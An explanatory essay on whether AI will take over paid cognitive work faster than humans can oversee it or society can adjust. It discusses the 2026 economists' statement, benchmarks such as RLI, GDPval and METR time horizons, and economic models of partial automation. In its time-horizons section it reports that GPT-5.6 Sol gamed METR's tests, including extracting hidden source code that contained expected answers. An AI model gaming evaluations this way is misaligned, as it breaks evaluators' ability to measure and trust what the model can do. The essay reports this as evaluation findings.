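# Will AI replace human cognitive work faster than people can oversee it and society can adjust?

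## The argument and the terms it uses

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, published "We Must Act Now", a short statement about what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to the economy. Axios' *Top economists' AI warning* (2026) printed it in full. The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They consider both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards possible. They therefore say that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics and build institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

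Four economists organised the statement: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Buie-Moltz (2026) reported in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* that Korinek is on leave from his university and heads a team on the economics of transformative AI at Anthropic, a leading AI company. In the official announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek explained the urgency by saying that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while "AI may give us only a few years."

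Two days later, nearly 2,000 people had signed. They ranged from Paul Krugman on the political left to Niall Ferguson on the right, and included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios attributed this breadth to a text that was "tight and vague", and a signature is weak evidence of what the signer expects. Daron Acemoglu, for example, is an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who for years played down forecasts of mass job loss. He signed while still doubting that AI will move as fast as its boosters think, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. He also helped revise the text, and the economics writer Noah Smith quotes him in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* as agreeing above all with the closing words about complementing humans.

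### Five claims

The signatories commit themselves only to what "may" and "could" happen. Some economists and AI researchers go further and argue that AI will take over human cognitive work faster than people can oversee it and faster than society can adjust. That argument has five parts:

1. AI will be able to do any cognitive task, meaning any task whose inputs and outputs are information, so that it needs no physical action (the capability claim).
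2. Firms will then use AI in place of people (the substitution claim).
3. People will not be able to check what AI systems do, correct it and answer for it at the pace at which the systems work (the checking claim).
4. Governments, courts, professions and customers will permit deployment to go that far (the permission claim).
5. Workers, firms, schools, and tax and welfare systems will adapt more slowly than the change arrives (the adjustment claim).

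Writers differ on how much the capability claim covers. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, included tasks that don't exist yet, which matters because workers have moved into new tasks in the past. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a still stronger version, a "country of geniuses in a data center". Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, spell this out as millions of systems, each at least as capable as the most brilliant people in nearly all kinds of thinking and 10 to 100 times as fast. They asked the contributors to a 2025 conference to assume that such a technology existed and work out what would follow, but did not offer it as a forecast.

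Evidence for one of the five claims does not settle the others, and the truth of one could make another less likely. If people cannot check AI's work, for example, they may use it less, which would slow substitution. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue the opposite in their 2026 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying the result, so firms deploy unverified work to save money. Whether they are right depends on what regulators, insurers and customers will tolerate, so the argument needs a separate claim about permission.

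The amount of substitution and its speed are also separate matters. In a country with 40 million office workers and careers that last 40 years, a million workers would retire each year. If machines took over all of these jobs at an even pace over 40 years, a million jobs would disappear each year as a million people retired, so nobody would have to lose a job. Young people would have to look for different work, but they would have decades of warning. The adjustment claim may therefore be false even if substitution is total.

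Now suppose that machines take over only a tenth of the jobs, but within two years. Of the 4 million people who hold those jobs, about 200,000 retire in that time, which leaves 3.8 million looking for work. Retirements from the other 36 million office jobs open up 1.8 million places. Even if the newly unemployed got all of those places and school-leavers got none, 2 million people would still need another kind of job. The change would have come too fast even though people still did nine-tenths of office work.

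Smith doubts the substitution claim because employment rates have hardly moved since before ChatGPT appeared. Those who see AI as a normal technology that firms will take decades to absorb also doubt it. Andrew McAfee, in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, and the economist John Cochrane, on a Cato Institute podcast, expect large effects but doubt the adjustment claim. McAfee does not believe the transformation will come within a few years, and Cochrane argues that workers found other things to do after every earlier invention.

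### Keynes and Nilsson

The adjustment claim is almost a century old. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes described a new disease called "technological unemployment", which occurs when people discover ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought that farming, mining and manufacturing might within his own lifetime need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. He was still optimistic, calling the problem "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicting that in a hundred years the standard of living in advancing countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930.

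Keynes's optimism depends on people finding those new uses for labour. A farmhand who lost his job to a tractor could work in a factory, because the tractor could not do factory work. If a machine could learn the factory job as well, he would no longer have that option.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil, and that people ought to welcome this because most of them would rather be doing something other than their jobs. In a 2005 remark quoted in *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022), he said that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He proposed to measure the field's progress with an "employment test" instead of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.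 At first he required programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, but according to *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he later required only that they have the potential to do so. Because the later version tests only capability, an AI system could pass it without employers replacing anyone.

### Faster, more reliable, at greater scale

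People who make the argument often say that AI will do cognitive work faster, more reliably and at greater scale than humans. A system can have one of these properties without the others. Speed is how long one task takes. Reliability is how often the result is right and how consistent the quality is between attempts. Scale is how many tasks can run at once. A program that drafts a contract in a minute but gets every fifth clause wrong is fast and unreliable. A program that needs a building full of chips to answer one question might be right every time but too expensive to run many copies at once.

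On reliability, Agrawal and colleagues recall a 2017 talk in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that a major limit on human performance is "noise", meaning scatter in judgments, as opposed to bias, which is a steady lean in one direction. A tired claims assessor, for example, may decide the same case differently on Monday and on Friday. Software can be much more consistent, but it can also be consistently wrong. A thousand copies of one program can all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a thousand clerks will make different mistakes, many of which their colleagues will catch.

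The biggest difference between software and a worker is that software can be copied. Raising and educating one accountant takes about twenty years. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can load that model onto as many machines as it can pay for, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a program running continuously works more than four times as many hours, apart from any difference in speed. Compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems, limits how many copies can run and for how long.

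Korinek bases his account of economic history on the same point. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce factor, and wages were low because population grew to whatever the land could feed. Then people learned to multiply machines and factories, which made workers the scarce factor and pushed wages up. AI that could replace workers would make labour as easy to reproduce as machines.

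A rough calculation shows how speed, scale and reliability combine. Say a person needs eight hours to write a report, and a reviewer needs one hour to check it. A system fifty times as fast writes the report in just under ten minutes and, running day and night, produces 150 a day. Checking those takes 150 hours, a full day's work for 19 reviewers. A hundred copies of the system would need nearly 1,900 reviewers. If one report in a hundred contains a serious error, the hundred copies produce 150 bad reports a day. Greater reliability would reduce the need for checking, whereas greater speed and scale increase it, so AI that gets "better" at a task may become easier or harder to oversee.

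### Tasks, jobs and pay

A task is a unit of work with a definite output, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Brynjolfsson gives the example of a radiologist. A machine may read mammograms better than she does, but her job includes 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient and agreeing on a care plan with other doctors. He and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That count predates ChatGPT and is weak evidence of what current systems can do, but automating a task is still different from automating a job.

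A machine is a substitute for a person when it does a task the person used to do. It is a complement when it makes the person's remaining tasks worth more. For example, an employer will pay far more for someone who can drive a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers per hour, and air travel grew so much as a result that airlines needed more pilots. One machine can be both at once. On the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane wishes that AI would answer his email. It would be a substitute for him in answering email and a complement to him in whatever he could do with the time saved.

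The capability claim matters because complementarity requires that some part of the job be left for people, either because the machine cannot do it or because customers want a human to do it. If AI can do *every* cognitive task, the only work left for people in a purely cognitive job is what customers prefer a person to do and what a person can still do more cheaply.

Comparative advantage is the usual reason economists give for thinking that there will always be work for people. Suppose Anna can draft 8 contracts or write 16 letters in a day, and Ben can draft 1 contract or write 8 letters, so Anna is better at both. Their office needs 8 letters a day. If Anna writes them, she spends half the day on letters and drafts 4 contracts in the other half. Ben drafts 1, for a total of 5. If Ben writes the letters instead, Anna can draft 8 contracts. Anna gives up half a contract for each letter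 she writes, while Ben gives up only an eighth, so Ben has the comparative advantage in letters even though he writes them more slowly. The office gains 3 contracts a day by giving him that work, and it can afford to pay him for it.

All of this depends on there being only one Anna. If a program of the same ability replaces her, and each copy costs $80 a day to run, a second copy can write the 8 letters in half a day for $40. No employer will then pay Ben more than $40 a day to write them. Ben still earns the most by writing letters, because the single contract he could draft instead would now fetch only $10. Comparative advantage determines which work he should do, but it doesn't guarantee that he can live on the pay. If the cost of computing halves, the most he can earn drops to $20, though the limit is higher if computing stays scarce and expensive. The economist Pascual Restrepo has built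 a full model on similar lines, in which wages may converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate what workers do.

The labour share is the part of national income that people earn by working; the rest goes to the owners of capital. It can fall while wages rise. If an economy grows from 100 to 200 and total pay goes from 60 to 70, workers are better off, but their share has dropped from 60% to 35%. Brynjolfsson thinks the drop still matters because of bargaining power. An employer who needs the knowledge in a worker's head has to keep her on reasonable terms. Once the same knowledge is in software, someone can own it, sell it and gather it in one place. Brynjolfsson writes that a fully automated economy could in principle share its income widely, but people living on payments from it would be in a weak position if whoever controlled the machines decided to stop the payments.

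## How much paid cognitive work AI can do

Researchers can't test AI on every cognitive task because nobody can list them all, so they give AI systems samples of paid work and compare the results with what professionals produced. Scores depend heavily on the sample. The best published score is about 16% on a set of freelance projects and 74% on a set of office tasks. In 2026, AI also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

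### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. The two groups started with 550 projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Clients had paid for this work, which includes 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing, data analysis and web applications. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to about 29 hours and $600.

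The AI system works as an agent that can open files, run software and act over many steps. It receives the client's brief and input files, then produces the finished work without help. Three reviewers compare this with the freelancer's own work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI passes. A half-usable product counts as a failure, so the rate leaves out any time a freelancer might save by starting from the AI's draft.

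When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent, the commercial product Manus, scored 2.5%. Reviewers found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. Other agents submitted corrupt files or drew a house that changed shape between views. The few successes were mostly in sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval.

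In July 2026 the Center published scores for three newer models in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%. The previous record was 4.17%. Scale Labs' leaderboard has no scores for the models released in the autumn, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so 15.8% is the newest figure but is probably outdated.

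The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, not 15.8%. Import AI quoted the number from the Center's announcement on July 6. The Center doesn't explain the change, but four projects may still have been unjudged in early July, since 38 successes out of 236 projects is 16.1% and 38 out of 240 is 15.8%. The difference hardly matters, because with only 240 projects the margin of error is about ±5 percentage points.

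A bigger complication is that the agents' working conditions improved along with the models. Agents in the first round had $30 of computing per project and, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), one hour to finish. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. That budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, because Anthropic charges more for that model. The better setup must explain some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, but it can't explain all of it. Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first agents and scored only about 4%. In July, Fable 5 also did far better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which worked under the new conditions too.

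The deliverables show the remaining gap better than the percentages do. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it submitted, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. The Center still relies on human judges partly because its automated judge missed such faults and passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did.

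The automation rate applies only to the remote work in the index, which covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose results take months to judge. It is weighted heavily toward images, video and sound, and little of it resembles the work of a bookkeeper or paralegal.

### Office tasks

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes closer to those jobs. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations in them where people do much of their work on a computer. Experts in each occupation wrote 30 tasks, 1,320 in total. In one, an account manager prepares a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. In another, a supervisor at a detective agency turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Other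 experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and either pick the better one or call a tie.

When the benchmark launched in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led, winning or tying on 47.6% of tasks, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, winning on 60% of tasks and tying on another 14%, according to Brand and Burnham.

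For the autumn 2026 models there is only a ranking. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, which compares models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how often a model would beat a professional. The results are converted into Elo ratings, in which a bigger lead means a higher chance of winning. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These differences are well within the margin of error. The model that anchors the scale has 1600 points, and on the usual Elo formula the leader would beat it about 82% of the time.

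Brand and Burnham, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed RLI, GDPval and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average human time | What the AI receives | Who judges | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | 240 | 29 hours | A brief and the necessary files | People, against a freelancer's work | 15.8% (July 2026) |
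| GDPval | 1,320 | 7 hours | A prompt and the necessary files | People, against an expert's work | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 2 hours | A prompt and a cluttered file system | An AI model, against a checklist | 30% (February 2026) |

Their main argument is that all these tasks are too self-contained to represent whole jobs. In an office, the account manager would first have to find out what the buyer wanted. She might have to work out which of four price lists was current, remember that her company no longer gives discounts to new customers, and revise the quote after a phone call. In GDPval somebody has already done most of this for her. AI is best at the part that remains, so a score of 74% overstates how much of her job it could take over. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores would change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending less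 time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

APEX-Agents seems to support them, since its tasks are shorter than GDPval's but come with irrelevant files and half-finished projects, and the best score was far lower. But the comparison isn't clean, because APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for AI. METR provides better evidence. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when graders assessed the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

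The argument is weaker for RLI because freelancers do receive a brief and a folder of files from a stranger, which makes a self-contained project fairly realistic. AI might also be able to interview the buyer and find the right price list, but a high GDPval score would not show that it can.

### Time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures AI capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

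The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do many of them against the clock and estimates the times for the rest. Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, using this formula for the probability p that the model completes a task of length t:

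p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. In March it found a mistake that had been flattening the curves, and METR (2026) corrected the 50% horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon remained a little over an hour. These two horizons imply a β of about 0.6, since 12 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 1.2 hours. If β were 2, the 80% horizon would be 6 hours.

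The gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons is large because the fitted curve is shallow, partly because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened the whole curve. To test the effect of those failures, METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the changed data showed strictly better performance. METR takes both horizons from the same curve, so neither is an independent measurement.

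The long-term trend is more trustworthy than any one of these figures. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so the measurement for a single model would have to be off by a factor of several to change the trend much. METR found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released since 2023, the doubling time on the current tasks was 131 days, or a little over four months.

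The best models now pass most of METR's tasks, which leaves too few failures to show where their abilities end. A handful of tasks can therefore move the estimate by hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts such attempts as failures, 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of the three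 a robust measurement.

A long horizon in software also doesn't always carry over to other work. In January 2026, one of the measure's creators wrote in a note from METR (2026) that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio applied to Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon in software would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes on those tasks. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for RLI but couldn't, because the models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They could finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

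### Mathematics

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a benchmark of research-level math problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI published two further results on the gaps between prime numbers along with the model. On the same page, Burnham, who co-wrote the cautious review of the economic benchmarks in February, called it the end of one era and the beginning of another.

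When Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra long professional documents and detailed questions about them, the model met every requirement on only 31% of attempts. Its rating on the company's version of GDPval was about 45 points lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that Astra took far fewer steps per task, 24 compared with 45, so it may have stopped too early.

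An AI system could do research mathematics and still struggle with a client's paperwork or an engagement ring, even though the mathematics is much harder for a person. Open problems in mathematics suit AI in several ways. The problem is stated completely, so nobody has to ask a client what they meant. The answer consists of words and symbols, so the system doesn't need to be good at interpreting images or using design software. And there is a definite standard for a correct proof, so a computer can check the proof if someone writes it in a formal language.

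That last feature also means that a system can fail many times without much harm. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, the attempts are independent, and a checker recognises a correct proof. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard the other attempts. A system could also produce 500 engagement ring designs, but somebody would have to open each one and inspect the prongs.

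Automatic checking also helps in training. Developers improve models by having them attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding the successes, which is easiest when a program can grade the attempts. METR points out in its note that anything a program can grade can become training material. AI will therefore probably advance fastest in mathematics and programming, and more slowly where success depends on a client being happy.

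The 2026 results in mathematics refute the common sceptical view that AI can only do routine work and that difficult, original thinking will remain with people. They are much weaker evidence that AI can do *every* cognitive task, since most paid work lacks the features that make mathematics convenient for AI. Still, AI is improving in its weak areas. Poor computer use is one of the main things that held agents back on RLI. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

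### Reliability over many steps

A system that is usually right can still be unreliable over a long piece of work. Suppose a job has 20 steps, a mistake in any of them spoils the result, and mistakes are independent. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 95% per step, that falls to about 36%. To get the whole job right 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

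Catching errors along the way greatly changes these numbers. If each step fails 5% of the time but a check finds and fixes four out of five mistakes, only 1% of steps remain wrong, and the success rate of the whole job rises from 36% to 82%. This is why an agent that tests its own code can complete long tasks without being nearly perfect at each step. It is also a reason to expect the critic agent in RLI to help, provided it can detect the faults.

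In practice, an AI's mistakes aren't independent, so a model with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR found that GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon is a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first third could hand those over with some confidence, but would otherwise have to check everything.

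METR says in a note that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. The existing tasks can't be used to measure a 99% time horizon. That would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, and almost none could contain errors, because a perfect system would look only 98% reliable on a benchmark with 2% of its tasks broken. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but this reflects the curve's poor fit on easy tasks more than the model's ability.

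### Speed and cost

AI is clearly faster than people when it succeeds, but how much money it saves depends on how often it fails. On the average RLI project, the freelancer took 29 hours and charged $600, while Fable 5 had a day and a budget of $150.

But the client doesn't know beforehand whether the AI's work will be acceptable. Suppose she tries Fable 5 first and hires a freelancer if it fails. If the model uses its full budget and succeeds 15.8% of the time regardless of the project's price, she spends $150 on the attempt and an average of $505 on freelancers. The total is $655, compared with $600 if she hires a freelancer straight away. Trying the model first saves money on average only if the attempt costs less than 15.8% of $600, or about $95.

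The model may well have stayed below that, because the Center set the $150 ceiling high enough that most projects would not reach it. But the client has to inspect the result, and an hour of her time at the freelancer's rate, about $21, lowers the break-even point to $74. Scale Labs' measure of cost savings leaves out the cost of failed projects, because it counts them as saving nothing rather than as losing money.

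These sums change quickly with the success rate and what the person charges. At a success rate of 50%, trying Fable 5 first would cost the client $450 on average, not counting the cost of checking, which saves a quarter. RLI's freelancers are also cheap. Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average RLI project. At $600 for those two hours, a $50 attempt would pay for itself if it succeeded more than one time in twelve, as long as the client could cheaply tell which attempts had succeeded.

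## Why firms may or may not replace people with capable machines

A client with a single project can only accept the AI's work or hire someone else. A firm that does the same task every day can also let AI do part of it and pay people to finish the job. AI may therefore be good enough to do most of a task without anybody finding it worthwhile to automate the rest.

### Full, partial or no automation

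Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model this choice for computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images. In their model, a firm picks the accuracy a that minimises the total cost of a task:

cost = W × (1 − δ × r(a)) + κ(a)

Here W is the cost of having people do everything, δ is the share of the work that AI could do in principle, r(a) is the fraction of that share that AI of accuracy a takes over, and κ(a) is the cost of building and running the AI. A more accurate system leaves less work for people but costs more. If r(a) is 1 at the accuracy that minimizes total cost, the firm automates the whole visual part of the task. If it is between 0 and 1, the firm automates some of that part and people do the rest. If no system saves as much as it costs, the firm buys none.

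The last gains in accuracy are often poor value because the labour saved rises roughly in proportion to the uncertainty that AI removes, while each further gain takes more data and computing than the one before. Li and colleagues measured this by training an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of task difficulty, training data and model size. For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part is defective, they estimate that a small system replaces 80.4% of the labour. A system with 4 times the data, 5 times the training steps and 20 times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) replaces an estimated 91.1%.

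Suppose a firm pays inspectors $100,000 a year for this work. The small system saves $80,400 and the larger one saves another $10,700, so the larger system is the better choice only if its extra cost is below $10,700 a year. If a supplier sold the same system to 100 such firms, the extra accuracy would be worth $1.07 million a year, which might easily pay for the extra training. Whether partial or full automation makes financial sense can therefore depend on the number of users, even when the technology is the same.

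Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, using a survey of 3,778 people who knew the occupations. If each firm has to develop its own system, automation is worthwhile for only 10.8% of the pay that goes to these tasks (8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation). If the whole economy shares each system, the figure rises to 99.6%, including 95.8% through full automation.

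Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their estimates support this for systems that one firm builds for itself but contradict it for systems that firms share. They treat sharing across the whole economy as an upper limit, but sharing within a narrowly defined industry is enough to make automation worthwhile for 96.7% of the pay. Where partial automation is the cheapest choice at that level of sharing, AI takes over 93.4% of the visual work on average. AI companies sell the same general models to everyone, so the shared case is probably the better guide to office work, although firms still pay to fit those models to their own records and rules.

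Computer vision is a small part of the economy, and even if firms fully shared their systems, the visual work worth automating would account for less than 4% of all US pay. If firms share systems within an industry, AI would take over about 24% of an airport security screener's working time, almost all of it through full automation, because screeners sort what they see into a few categories. Visual tasks take up 13% of zoologists' working time, but AI would take over only about 6% of their working time, because telling more than 250 species apart requires a much more expensive system.

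### Jobs as bundles

If AI can do the visual part of an airport screener's job, and that part is a quarter of the work, the airport could in principle employ a quarter fewer screeners, but only if it can separate that part from the rest. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that the effect of AI depends on the cost of breaking up a job, because labour markets set a price for jobs, not tasks. AI takes over part of a job when its tasks can be separated at low cost (a weak bundle), but the job stays whole when separating them costs too much (a strong bundle). According to Princeton's summary of Garicano's argument, radiology is a strong bundle. It is now one of the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists.

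Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, gives several reasons why the tasks bundled into a job stay together. If a job is split between a person and a machine, somebody has to coordinate them. Doing one task can also make a worker better at the next. For example, a lawyer who has read all the documents asks better questions in court. Some cognitive work also requires somebody to be physically present. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, give surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as examples.

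Bad work on one task can also ruin the others. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe but does not end up with dinner. Economists call production like this an O-ring technology, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models it by multiplying the quality of all the tasks together.

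A small improvement in a machine can move a whole task from a person to the machine. Suppose a job has three tasks and a worker does each at 90% of perfect quality. If the value of the result is the product of the three qualities, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73% of the maximum. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the other two and might raise them to 95%. With a machine that reaches 80% on its task, the result is worth about 72%, so the firm may prefer to leave the task with the worker. With a machine that reaches 82%, the result is worth about 74%, so the firm may prefer the machine.

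### When only one task is left

Dependence between tasks can raise the value of a worker's time and later eliminate it. A hypothetical town has 100 tax advisers who each work 40 hours a week. Each case takes ten hours, nine for calculating and drafting and one for talking with the client. At $1,000 per case, an adviser's hour brings in $100, and clients buy 400 cases a week.

Now AI does the nine hours of desk work for $20 per case. The 100 advisers can handle 4,000 cases a week, and the price falls until clients want that many. That price might be $200 if many people who used to do their own taxes now hire an adviser. After paying for the AI, an adviser brings in $180 an hour, almost twice as much as before, even though AI does 90% of the job.

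Demand might grow much less. Suppose an adviser's hour still brings in $100 when a case is priced at $120, but clients want only 2,000 cases a week at that price. Then either half the advisers leave or they all accept less than $100 an hour.

Finally, AI can also handle the conversation with the client, for $5. The whole case now costs $25, so no client will pay a human adviser more than $5 for that hour unless they prefer talking to a person. With strong demand, the value of the adviser's hour rises from $100 to $180 and then falls to $5, as AI becomes steadily more capable.

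Dario Amodei made the optimistic half of this argument in May 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%, which will grow until it fills the whole job. He immediately added that AI is developing faster than any earlier technology. If he is right, advisers may not earn $180 an hour for long.

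Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that pay can rise under partial automation, so they think indices that average the automation risk of a job's tasks overstate how many people will lose their work. But such indices also make a job look 90% safe when AI can do one task in ten, even if a firm could easily hand the rest of the job to somebody cheaper.

The price of AI also matters. If AI did the desk work for $850 per case instead of $20, firms would still automate it, because advisers charge $900 for those nine hours. But a case would then cost $950, and clients might buy only 420 a week, which is enough work for 10 or 11 advisers. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) concludes more generally that workers are better off if AI outperforms them by a wide margin. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than workers replaces them without lowering prices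 much.

Adoption can be sudden when tasks depend on one another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a series of steps, in which AI can do neighbouring steps as one block. Suppose a job has five steps of 20 minutes each, and a person spends 15 minutes per block briefing the AI and checking its work. If AI can do only the first, third and fifth steps, it saves 60 minutes of work but needs 45 minutes of supervision, a gain of 15 minutes. Once it can also do the second and fourth steps, all five form one block that needs only 15 minutes of supervision, and the gain rises to 85 minutes. A firm that barely uses AI today could therefore have good reason to use it for nearly everything after the next improvement.

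Automation may be much slower in its final stages. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that improves as it gathers data. Even when the modeled economy eventually automates every task, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power law in time. For example, if that share were inversely proportional to time, each halving would take twice as long as the last. If people still did 10% of tasks after 10 years, they would do 5% after 20 years and 2.5% after 40.

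### Ten people instead of thirty-five

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, has applied this kind of reasoning to the Council of Economic Advisers, which he chaired from 2013 to early 2017. The council is a small group in the White House that advises the US president. In an interview for Irwin's *AI economic research is getting really good* (2026), he said that if he had to choose between 20 staff members and today's AI, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems."

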